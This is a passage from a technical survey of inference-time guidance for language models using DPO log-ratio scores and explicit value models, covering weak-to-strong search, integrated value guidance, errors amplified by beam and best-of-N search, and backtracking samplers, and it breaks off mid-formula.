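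This problem doesn't affect complete responses, because a complete response's ideal implicit reward differs from its true reward only by a constant that depends on the prompt, regardless of which model wrote it. In the example, every correct answer scores 0.64 and every wrong one −0.36, whether it starts with A or B. A pair of small models with an accurate implicit reward can therefore choose the best of several complete answers from a large model, even if the small models couldn't have written them.

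The implicit reward still has to be accurate on the large model's text, and the level of the scores again depends on which model wrote it. When the large model chooses the next token, the small pair's average token log-ratio is

$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{large}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{large}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}})\big].$$

This is positive where the large model's probabilities are closer to the small tuned model's than to the small reference model's, and negative where they are closer to the reference model's. An imperfectly trained pair could therefore favour long or short answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

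### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the small pair to choose among pieces of text that the large model has written, instead of changing its probabilities. Their chunk-level beam search has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep ($W$), the number of continuations to draw from each ($K$) and the length of each continuation in tokens ($L$). It works as follows:

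1. Start with $W$ empty responses to the prompt.
2. For each unfinished response, draw $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens from the large model.
3. Compute the small pair's prefix score for each of the resulting $WK$ candidates.
4. Keep the $W$ candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.
5. Repeat until every kept response has ended, then return the one with the highest score.

The method is equivalent to best-of-N sampling when $W = 1$ and each chunk is long enough to hold a whole answer, and to ordinary beam search when each chunk is one token and every possible next token is a candidate. The large model only has to supply text, so the small models can have a different vocabulary, and the method works even on models that users can reach only through an API. Drawing the candidates from the large model also limits how far the search can stray from what that model would normally write.

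To justify ranking unfinished text, Zhou and colleagues rely on the result that a prefix score equals a change in soft value. They note that the searched model may not achieve this value, but argue that the score still indicates how good a partial response is in the long run. The score would not indicate this in the A/B example. Suppose a search with $W$ = 1 and $K$ = 2 draws two first tokens, keeps the one with the higher score, then draws two endings and keeps the better one. It drops A whenever it draws both A and B, and finds a correct answer 80% of the time. Best-of-N with $N$ = 2, which chooses the better of two complete answers, would succeed 88% of the time, and the same search with the large model's own soft values would succeed 91% of the time. Comparing the search with best-of-N therefore helps test whether the prefix scores suit the large model.

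Zhou and colleagues' first experiments allow this comparison. They used DPO to tune GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on artificial preferences from a "gold" reward model, which they also used to grade the results. The tasks were continuing film reviews positively and summarizing Reddit posts. The table gives the average gold reward. Both guided methods handle 16 candidates at a time, and the search keeps four of them after every five tokens.

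| Large model | Reviews: unguided | Best of 16 | Search | Summaries: unguided | Best of 16 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 2.13 | 4.04 | 4.84 | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 3.12 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.92 | 3.16 | 4.20 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

The search beat best-of-16 in all eight cases, so the small pair's prefix scores helped predict how the larger models' text would turn out. These tasks probably suit the method because a review that begins "I loved" is likely to end positively whichever model finishes it. A mathematical idea, however, may be useful only to a model that can carry it out. Zhou and colleagues do not establish whether the search helps on tasks with a correct answer, where the gap between small and large models should matter more.

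Early scores were also less reliable for summaries than for reviews. When the search on GPT-2-XL kept only the top one of 16 candidates after every five tokens, the summaries averaged −0.20, about the same as best-of-16. Keeping eight raised the average to 1.01. For reviews, keeping only the top one worked well, scoring 4.61. Emulated fine-tuning with the best of five strengths also outperformed the search on reviews for the GPT-2 models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough for reviews, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

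They then steered chat models with off-the-shelf pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The next table gives length-corrected win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 when Zephyr-7B-beta and its untuned version are the guide. Zephyr's own win rate was 13.2%. The token-by-token method is emulated fine-tuning, which works only when the guide and the steered model share a vocabulary.

| Large model | Unguided | Token by token | Best-of-N | Search |
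|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 |

A guide that wins 13% of the time can thus improve a model that wins 34% of the time. But best-of-N, which compares only finished answers, accounts for between half and nine tenths of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues remark that best-of-N brings little or no improvement over the strong models, which doesn't fit these figures. Their remark fits better with the results for their second guide, a Tulu 2 pair. With that guide, best-of-N lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 22.9% to 22.4%, whereas the search raised it to 26.0%.

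The search scored higher than best-of-N in all ten pairings of guide and large model, though sometimes by only about half a point. With 805 prompts, chance can easily produce a difference that small, so the consistency across pairings is better evidence that scoring unfinished text helped. These results are from 2024, on models that are now several generations old, and they measure chat quality as judged by another model.

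### Implicit and explicit guides compared

The main alternative to a small pair is an explicit value model, which takes a partial response and predicts its final reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*. They trained the explicit model to predict the complete response's reward from every prefix of the responses in a preference dataset. It therefore learns what rewards responses in the dataset tend to receive, so its values don't describe the large model's continuations either.

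They used each kind of score both to change the probabilities of single tokens and to rank five-token chunks in a search. The table gives gold rewards on the same two tasks for GPT-2-XL steered by guides built from the smallest GPT-2.

| Guidance | Reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | −0.89 |
| Implicit, on tokens | 4.47 | −0.60 |
| Explicit, on tokens | 2.57 | −0.84 |
| Implicit, on chunks | 4.54 | 0.53 |
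| Explicit, on chunks | 4.84 | 1.48 |
| Implicit, on both | 5.25 | 0.23 |
| Implicit on tokens, explicit on chunks | 5.41 | 1.57 |

The implicit scores did better token by token and the explicit ones did better on chunks, so the researchers used each where it did better and called the combination Integrated Value Guidance. They say they have no theory to explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that the explicit model's training target is the same for every prefix of a response, so the model learns little about differences between neighbouring tokens. It may also give a high value to a token that makes no sense in context, because it never saw such text in training. The implicit score, a log-ratio between two small models, is less prone to this error because both models usually give such a token a low probability.

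Using implicit scores both to guide tokens and to rank chunks made summaries worse than using them only to rank chunks, for all three steered GPT-2 models. For GPT-2-medium, the average fell from −0.97 to −1.77. If token guidance has already pushed every candidate towards text that the small pair scores too highly, ranking the candidates by the same scores can't correct the error. A separately trained scorer has different errors, which may be why the mixed method worked better.

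On AlpacaEval 2, the fairest comparison is the one in which both guides started from Llama-2-7B and used the UltraFeedback data. In a search over 30-token chunks, the explicit guide gave higher win rates for all four chat models:

| Large model | Unguided | Implicit on chunks | Explicit on chunks | Implicit on tokens, explicit on chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
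| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.9 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |

Adding implicit token guidance to the explicit search helped the two Llama-2 models but not the two Mistral models. The guide was a Llama-2 model, so its scores may have suited Llama-2 continuations better. The Mistral models were also stronger to begin with, which could equally explain the difference.

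The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 25.6% to 33.8% for Mixtral, comes from a less even comparison, in which the implicit guide was the Tulu 2 pair and the explicit guide came from a high-ranking reward model built on Llama 3. The explicit search alone reached 32.5%, so the log-ratios contributed little of that gain.

Explicit guidance on single tokens made Mistral-7B's answers much worse, as rated by a separate reward model. Their average rating fell from 2.05 to −0.85 with the UltraFeedback guide and to −8.01 with the stronger guide. Implicit guidance on single tokens raised the rating slightly with both guides.

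Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Merge and Guide* that explicit token guidance can work well. They steered models based on Llama-2-7B towards two goals at once, with the user choosing the balance. They measured success by hypervolume, the area a method's results cover when scores on the two goals are plotted against each other. Their implicit guides compared a fine-tuned model with versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning, not DPO.

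| Goals | No guide | Implicit guide | Explicit guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 9.46 | 9.65 | 10.95 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.87 | 7.12 | 7.18 |
| Faithful and well-liked summaries | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.58 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the large difference in the first row to the humour model, which repeatedly drifted too far from its starting point during training, so training had to stop early. The log-ratios of this poorly converged model gave noisy guidance, while the explicit model learned to predict humour scores within a few thousand steps. This explanation is reasonable because poor tuning produces poor log-ratios, but they did not retrain the humour model to see whether the guidance improved.

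Unlike the explicit model in Integrated Value Guidance, theirs outputs a value for every possible next token at once, and the models it steered were closely related to it. Either difference might explain why it succeeded on single tokens, so the rule that implicit scores suit tokens and explicit ones suit chunks probably depends on how developers build the explicit model. The implicit guide needs less compute where a tuned model already exists. Each explicit guide took about 22 GPU hours to train, whereas the implicit guides reused models that the researchers had already tuned for another part of the method.

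### Fitting the guide to the model it steers

Explicit value models also raise the question of which model is assumed to finish the text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one prefix leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, and another always leads to 4. A value model trained on the reference model's average outcomes scores these prefixes 0 and 4, and so steers away from the best response. Soft values would favour the first prefix at any β below about 3. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a value should not depend on the reference model, and train their value model to predict the highest reward reachable from each prefix.

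This removes the mismatch between small and large models but discards useful information. In the A/B example, both tokens would have a value of 1 because both can lead to a correct answer, even though the large model succeeds far more often after A. If the decoder can't reliably find the best continuation, the average outcome matters too.

Another approach is to estimate values from text that the guided model writes. In *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that guidance changes which continuations follow a prefix, so values learned from the unguided model become outdated. They have the guided model write new responses and retrain the value model on them. In a dialogue task, a second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1.

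The same paper also has evidence that mismatched guides can work. A value model trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised that model's score on an instruction-following task by 11.8 points. It raised the scores of a 1-billion and an 8-billion model by 11.5 and 12.8 points. This shows that values can transfer within a family of models, at least for general answer quality. The comparison includes no value model trained on the 8-billion model's own answers, so we can't tell how much the mismatch reduced the gain.

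In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) take the token scores from the large model itself. They argue that small guides limit performance because the large model ends up imitating them. This does not follow for log-ratio guidance of moderate strength, which does not change the large model's probabilities where tuning did not change the small model's, as in the Canberra and Sydney example. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, most of the steered chat models also still performed much better than their guides.

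Shen and colleagues prompt the large model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and measure how much each token's log-probability differs between the two prompts. They use the large differences as token rewards to train a small "doctor" model. During decoding, they multiply the large model's probabilities by the doctor's. They report better results than full DPO tuning. But the decoding formula does not divide by an untuned version of the doctor, so the doctor's factual mistakes can affect the output. The token rewards also ignore the direction of the difference, so a word that is much more likely under the unhelpful prompt still gets a positive reward if it appears in a preferred answer.

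## What search does with errors in the scores

A search generates many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because a large error raised its score, and a search that examines more candidates finds more of both kinds. Some search rules give bad results even when every score is exact.

### Searching for the likeliest response

For an ideally tuned model, ranking partial responses by prefix score ranks them by soft value. Adding β times the reference model's log-probability to the prefix score gives β times the tuned model's log-probability. A search with exact soft values, as Rafailov and colleagues set it up, therefore amounts to a search for the tuned model's most probable response. Ordinary beam search on the tuned model does this without a reward model or a value model.

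A search that ranks candidates by the prefix score alone, as weak-to-strong search does, leaves out the reference term. When the responses are complete and the scores are exact, it looks for the response with the highest reward, however unlikely the text is.

A tuned model's most probable response can be one it hardly ever writes. Suppose β is 0.2 and the reference model gives a one-word answer a probability of 1%, while a million good answers split a total probability of 50% equally. The good answers earn a reward of 1, and everything else, including the one-word answer, earns 0. Ideal tuning multiplies the weight of each good answer by $e^5$, or about 148, but each still has less than a hundredth of the weight of the one-word answer. A perfect likelihood search therefore returns the one-word answer, which the tuned model would write about once in 7,500 attempts. Sampling gives a good answer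 99% of the time. The KL penalty favours variety among responses, which a search for a single response does not account for.

### More beams, longer summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tested likelihood search on their Reddit summarization model, a tuned version of Pythia. They trained the model with three values of β and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with human-preferred summaries. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted this as over-optimization of the learned reward.

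Their sample outputs show one way this happens. Given a post about a shop worker who pricked her hand on a discarded syringe, the model with 20 beams summarizes the post, then copies it from the beginning until the text breaks off mid-sentence. This does not happen with every post. The 5-beam and 20-beam summaries of a post about a man in a wheelchair differ by one comma.

Likelihood alone does not explain the extra length, because every added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. But copying lowers the log-probability only slightly. Suppose a 40-token summary has an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, for a total of −27.7. Copying 400 more tokens at a probability of 0.99 each lowers the total only to −31.7 and raises the average per token from −0.69 to −0.07. Many beam-search programs divide the total by the length, so they would score the copied version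 much higher. Rafailov and colleagues do not say whether theirs did.

The reference model may also assign high probability to copying. If so, the failure comes from the reference term rather than from errors in the log-ratios. Running the same beam search on the reference model would help separate these explanations. The improvement at five beams is also ambiguous because the samples were generated at a temperature of 1, so some of the gain may come from less random text.

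They found a similar pattern in a 6-billion-parameter model that CarperAI had tuned for the same task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the problem is not limited to DPO. Using two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, but using more lowered the win rate and lengthened them.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search compares equally good candidates, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the candidate with the largest error, so the winner's expected error is 1.5 for 10 candidates and 2.5 for 100.

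Real candidates differ in quality. If quality varies as much as the errors do and is independent of them, half of the winner's expected lead comes from quality and the rest from error. The third column below gives the winner's expected quality in that case.

| Candidates | Winner's error if all are equally good | Winner's quality if quality varies | The same, with rare overrated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
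| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

With independent normal errors, quality keeps rising as the search widens, but by less than the scores do. These errors alone therefore cannot explain a fall like the one in the Pythia test. The last column adds a rare type of failure, which makes up one candidate in 1,000. It has a quality of −5 and a score of 10, so the search picks it whenever it appears. The chance that it appears is about 1% with ten candidates and 63% with 1,000, so quality rises at first and then falls as the search widens. Yuan and colleagues' DPO scorer, which chose solutions well but wrote poor ones, probably had errors of this kind.

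### Errors over successive decisions

A search that prunes unfinished text repeats this selection many times. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse searches that use a process reward model in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. The search fails if it drops every viable candidate at any step.

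Take a greedy search, which keeps one candidate. Let there be $N_+$ viable and $N_-$ non-viable candidates, with scores that have independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate would have over any non-viable one without these errors. For any number $a$, the theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\ \ge\ \Phi(a)^{N_+}\Big[1-\Phi\big(a+\Gamma/\sigma\big)^{N_-}\Big],$$

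where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate's error is below $a\sigma$. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate's error exceeds $a\sigma+\Gamma$, which is enough to overtake them all.

Suppose one of ten candidates is viable and leads the others by two standard deviations. The best choice of $a$ gives a lower bound of about 15% on the failure rate, which direct calculation shows is 33%. With five viable candidates out of ten and the same lead, the failure rate is only 1.8%. A weak generator therefore makes failure more likely both by supplying fewer good candidates and by supplying more bad ones that might score high by chance. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds chances for error.

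The risk of leaving a viable path grows with each step. If the same odds held for ten decisions in a row, the greedy search would stay on a viable path 84% of the time with five viable candidates per step, but 2% of the time with only one.

The theorem assumes that every failure is final, which is too strict for a model that checks its work. Such a model can write "that step was wrong" and start again, so almost any partial solution can still reach the right answer, and few prefixes are non-viable by the formal definition. The theorem is more useful if "viable" means that the generator has a realistic chance of finishing correctly, but under that definition a search can recover from some bad decisions.

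Search fails less often when it keeps more candidates. In the case with one viable candidate out of ten, keeping three instead of one lowers the failure rate from 33% to about 10%, because at least three bad candidates must now score higher than the viable one for it to be discarded.

That calculation assumes independent errors. An error that all candidates share does not affect the ranking. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected advantage of the winner among 100 equally good candidates falls from 2.5 to 1.25 standard deviations. Errors that only some candidates share are more dangerous. Suppose an early phrase scores 0.3 too high and the scores of its continuations differ by at most 0.1. Every continuation carries the extra 0.3, so this single error can let them fill all five places in a beam and push out every candidate without the phrase.

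Joo and Klabjan propose a selection rule that assumes similar partial solutions have similar errors. The rule subtracts from a set's total score the largest total error the set could have under that assumption. This penalty is $B\sqrt m$ for $m$ unrelated candidates and $Bm$ for $m$ near-copies, where $B$ is the assumed size of the errors. If $B$ is 0.3, four near-copies that each score 0.9 total 3.6 before the penalty and 2.4 after it. Four unrelated candidates that each score 0.8 total 3.2 before the penalty and 2.6 after it, so the rule selects the unrelated candidates.

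In a test on 100 competition problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores reduced accuracy by 12.7% of its original level for ordinary search and by 1.4% for search with this rule. With so few problems, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Joo and Klabjan's theorem and experiments concern explicit process reward models, and their noise model fits log-ratios poorly. It assumes that errors are independent and do not grow as a solution progresses. In a tuned model, prefix scores share the errors of all the tokens they have in common, and those errors can accumulate with length. The paper's probabilities therefore do not apply to tuned models, but its general argument does. Choosing the highest score favours overrated candidates, and pruning can make the loss permanent.

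### Ranking finished samples or pruning along the way

Best-of-N can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most N, because the response must first appear among the N samples. Suppose a search instead draws four continuations at each of 50 steps and keeps one each time. It generates about as much text as best-of-4, but it can multiply a response's probability by up to 4 at every step, or by up to $4^{50}$ (about $10^{30}$) overall. The search can therefore reach text that the generator would almost never write, and nobody has tested the scores on such text.

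*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared tree search with choosing among finished solutions on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and an explicit process reward model from the same family. Choosing the best of eight finished solutions by the score of the last step gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9%. Monte Carlo tree search, which in this study completed solutions from many points and judged each point by the scores of the finished solutions, reached 71.2%. Both searches used much more computation than best-of-8, and neither differed significantly from it in accuracy.

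Greedy search was slightly but significantly worse, at 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. Better candidates were available, since at least one of eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution of any length, reached only 46.0%.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute these results to unreliable scores for early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of the solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This decline is weak evidence that early scores are less reliable, because even exact values predict the outcome less well when more of the solution remains to be written. The correlation of 0.5 is stronger evidence of errors in the scores, because exact values near the end would correlate almost perfectly with correctness.

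Joo and Klabjan compared best-of-N with beam search, using an explicit process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The budget is 16 or 64 candidates, and beam search keeps a quarter of them at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "robust" means beam search with their penalty.

| Generator and test | Best of 16 | Search, 16 | Robust, 16 | Best of 64 | Search, 64 | Robust, 64 |
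|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
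| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

With 16 candidates, ordinary search rarely matched best-of-N. With 64, it beat best-of-N in all four comparisons for Phi but in none for Qwen. Its accuracy rose with the larger budget in all eight rows, so widening the search did not lower quality here. However, the results show that pruning by imperfect scores can waste effort, especially when the search keeps few candidates.

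The robust search usually did better than ordinary search, but by less than Joo and Klabjan's headline improvement of 17–35% suggests. That figure is relative and depends heavily on the 30-problem AIME tests. At the larger budget, the average relative gains in the table are 3% for Qwen and 9% for Phi.

For log-ratio scores, this comparison favours having one model propose complete solutions and a DPO-tuned model rank them, as the earlier method V-STaR does. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that drawing candidates from a separate model helps prevent the failures they saw in deeper search. But weak-to-strong search beat best-of-N on chat tasks, so pruning partial responses can help when early text predicts the outcome well.

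Ranking finished samples also carries some risk, because too many samples can favour responses that exploit the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the number of samples as something to tune. Its method, Best-of-Poisson, draws this number from a Poisson distribution, and the developer adjusts a single parameter to control how strongly the selection favours high scores. The resulting distribution of responses is close to the one that best trades expected reward against KL divergence. Choosing the parameter well still requires measuring true quality.

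### Length, the easiest error to exploit

A search can exploit length without finding a rare mistake. If tokens tend to have positive log-ratios, adding more of them raises the total.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, used Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to sample 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2024, then added up the model's log-ratios against Qwen2.5-7B-Base over the tokens of each solution. In every solution, the running total rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than right ones, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is unreliable for choosing between them.

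The measured model was trained with reinforcement learning rather than preference tuning, and the plot covers a single problem. But part of the result would also hold for a DPO model, because the average log-ratio of text sampled from the tuned model cannot be negative. The size of the effect depends on the model.

Even a very small average per token can outweigh correctness. At 0.0005 per token, 4,000 extra tokens add 2 points to a solution's score, twice the difference between a right and a wrong answer when rewards are 1 and 0.

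If the reference model generates the candidates, the bias tends to favour short answers instead. Dividing by length does not reliably fix this, because it can misrank responses even when the scores are exact.

Explicit scorers can have a similar problem if a program adds up their step scores. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, choosing among eight solutions by the sum of their step scores gave 67.6% accuracy, about 5 points lower than choosing by the last step's score. Extra steps raise the sum whenever their scores are positive, which probably explains much of the gap.

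DPO training can itself push a model towards long answers. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over-optimized DPO models produce overly long text with meaningless repetition. A search that starts from such a model may find many long candidates.

### Exact scores, wrong search rule

Better scores would not prevent every failure. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* constructs a case in which beam search fails even with exact soft values. In its example with 20 tokens, each token is 0 or 1, and the reference model chooses between them at random. If the first token is 1, the reward is 0.5 whatever follows. If the first token is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. β is about 0.08.

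After a first token of 1, the soft value is 0.50. After a first token of 0, it is 0.44, because the reference model completes the required run of zeros only once in 1,024 attempts. Tokens 2 to 10 do not affect the reward, so these values stay the same until the eleventh token. After ten tokens, 512 prefixes start with 1, and all of them outrank every prefix that starts with 0. A beam search that keeps 512 or fewer candidates therefore drops every path to the best reward and ends with a reward of 0.5.

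Sampling from the ideally tuned model does better. A third of its responses earn a reward of 1 and nearly all the others earn 0.5, for an average of 0.67. Ten samples include a best response 98% of the time. Likelihood beam search on the same model fails as before, although the responses with a reward of 1 are the model's most probable ones. The reference model gives every prefix of the same length the same probability, so likelihood and soft value rank the prefixes identically. Rafailov and colleagues' equivalence describes what a search maximizes but does not guarantee that a beam search finds the maximum.

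Despite this failure, a greedy search that checks every next token always finishes with a reward at least as high as the prompt's soft value. A soft value is an exponential average over the next tokens, so at least one of them has a soft value no lower than the current one, and the search can always choose it. If rewards are only 1 or 0 and a correct answer is possible, the prompt's soft value is above 0, so this search always finds a correct answer. The example therefore needs a third reward level to make the safe option attractive.

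Small errors in the values can also distort sampling, and the effect is easier to notice in long responses. In another example from the same paper, the tokens are a, b and c, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The estimated values, on the exponential scale $e^{V/\beta}$, are exact except that they are 10% too high for every prefix ending in a. A sampler that uses them to choose each token picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in 100 tokens. In 10,000 tokens, the expected number of a's is 5,238 instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations, so the sampler hardly ever produces the mixture of a's and b's that is typical with exact values.

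Log-ratio scores avoid this kind of growth because the prefix scores always agree with the model's own scores for complete responses. Sampling from the reference model with these scores reproduces the tuned model. If every value is within 1% of the truth on the exponential scale and the values are consistent in this way, the paper's upper bound on the difference between the sampler's distribution and the ideal one is about 14%, whatever the length. Without this consistency, the bound is about 14% times the number of steps, so beyond seven steps it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

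The guarantee behind this advantage takes the error in complete responses as given, but that error can grow with length. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the probability of a 500-token response is off by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The guarantee also covers only sampling, not searching for the highest score, and it assumes that the scores guide the reference model they belong to.

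### Letting the search go back

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes a sampler called VGB that can delete text as well as add it. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the estimated value of a partial response on the exponential scale. At each step, VGB does the following:

1. With probability one half, stay at the current text.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token $a$ the weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s,a)$, and give deleting the last token the weight $\hat V(s)$.
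3. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

With exact values, the weights of the next tokens add up to $\hat V(s)$, so from the middle of a response the sampler is equally likely to move forwards or backwards. If a prefix has an estimated value of 0.8 but its continuations average only 0.2, the sampler goes back 80% of the time. It can therefore use later estimates to correct an earlier one, which beam search cannot do once it has dropped the alternatives.

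This works because multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the reference model's probability of writing that prefix gives each connection between a text and the same text with one token added the same weight in both directions. In the long run, such a walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete response has only one connection, with weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the final reward is exact, this weight is proportional to the ideal tuned model's probability for the response. Errors in the scores of partial responses change how long the walk takes, but not the final proportions among complete responses.

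The guarantee requires every intermediate value to be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. Apart from logarithmic factors, the walk then needs about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps for a response of length $H$. It may stop on unfinished text and have to be run again, which raises the total to about $H^3$. Before constant factors, that is 8,000 steps for a response of 20 blocks but 125 million for one of 500 single tokens, so backtracking over blocks is more practical. With weaker assumptions about the errors, and without exact final rewards, the paper proves only that VGB gives most good responses a reasonable probability.

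In one experiment, VGB and step-by-step samplers completed strings of balanced brackets. The simplest step-by-step sampler made most of its mistakes at positions 4 to 8 out of 17, and the average estimated value fell soon after each mistake. The value model's estimates could therefore reveal an error well before the end of the string, even though they had not prevented it. VGB offered a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than the alternatives, though its benefits required extra computation in most of the paper's experiments.

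With log-ratio scores alone, VGB would reproduce the tuned model more slowly than ordinary sampling. These scores are consistent, so the weights of the next tokens always add up to the value of the prefix, and a bad path never triggers extra backtracking. To improve on the tuned model, VGB needs an independent check on finished responses, such as a grader with access to the right answer. Even then, modest errors in the scores can greatly increase the number of steps in the guarantee when β is small. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in a prefix score becomes a factor of 7.4 on the exponential scale. The number of steps scales with the fourth power of that factor, so it grows about 3,000-fold.

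## Using the scores as rewards in further training

Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it writes high-scoring text by itself, whereas a search has to find such text each time it runs and leaves the model unchanged. Errors in the scores do more harm in reinforcement learning because the model learns to repeat whatever they reward.

Training raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to $A_t$, an estimate of that token's advantage. If the only signal is an outcome reward $R$, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every token in the response gets the same $A_t$. With token log-ratios, $A_t$ can vary from token to token.

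### Reward, baseline or advantage

Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, $q_t$ the prefix score just before it, and $\hat r$ the implicit reward of the complete response. Developers add the scores to the outcome reward in three ways. (The formulas omit the averages that most algorithms subtract from them.)

| Role of the scores | $A_t$ | When the best policy stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $R+\hat r-q_t$ | If the totals $R+\hat r$ rank the responses correctly |
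| Baseline | $R-q_t$ | Always |
| Advantage | $R+\ell_t$ | If the scores favour the right tokens at each point |

When the log-ratios are used as rewards, $A_t$ includes their sum from token $t$ to the end, which is $\hat r-q_t$. Suppose a right answer has an implicit reward of 0.6 and a prefix score of 0.2 halfway through. $A_t$ for the next token is then 1.4 if the scores are used as rewards and 0.8 if they are used as a baseline.

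The shaping theorem applies to the baseline, which amounts to a potential that drops to zero at the end token. The baseline should therefore leave the optimum unchanged and may speed up learning, however poor the scores are. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same optimum when the scores change the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets the model exploit steps that score too high.

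### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first tune a model with DPO and then use its log-ratios as rewards for PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization, gives every token the reward

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

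where $\pi$ is the policy in training. The end token also earns $\beta_3\,r(x,y)$, the score of a small explicit reward model. If training reached its optimum, the policy would be proportional to

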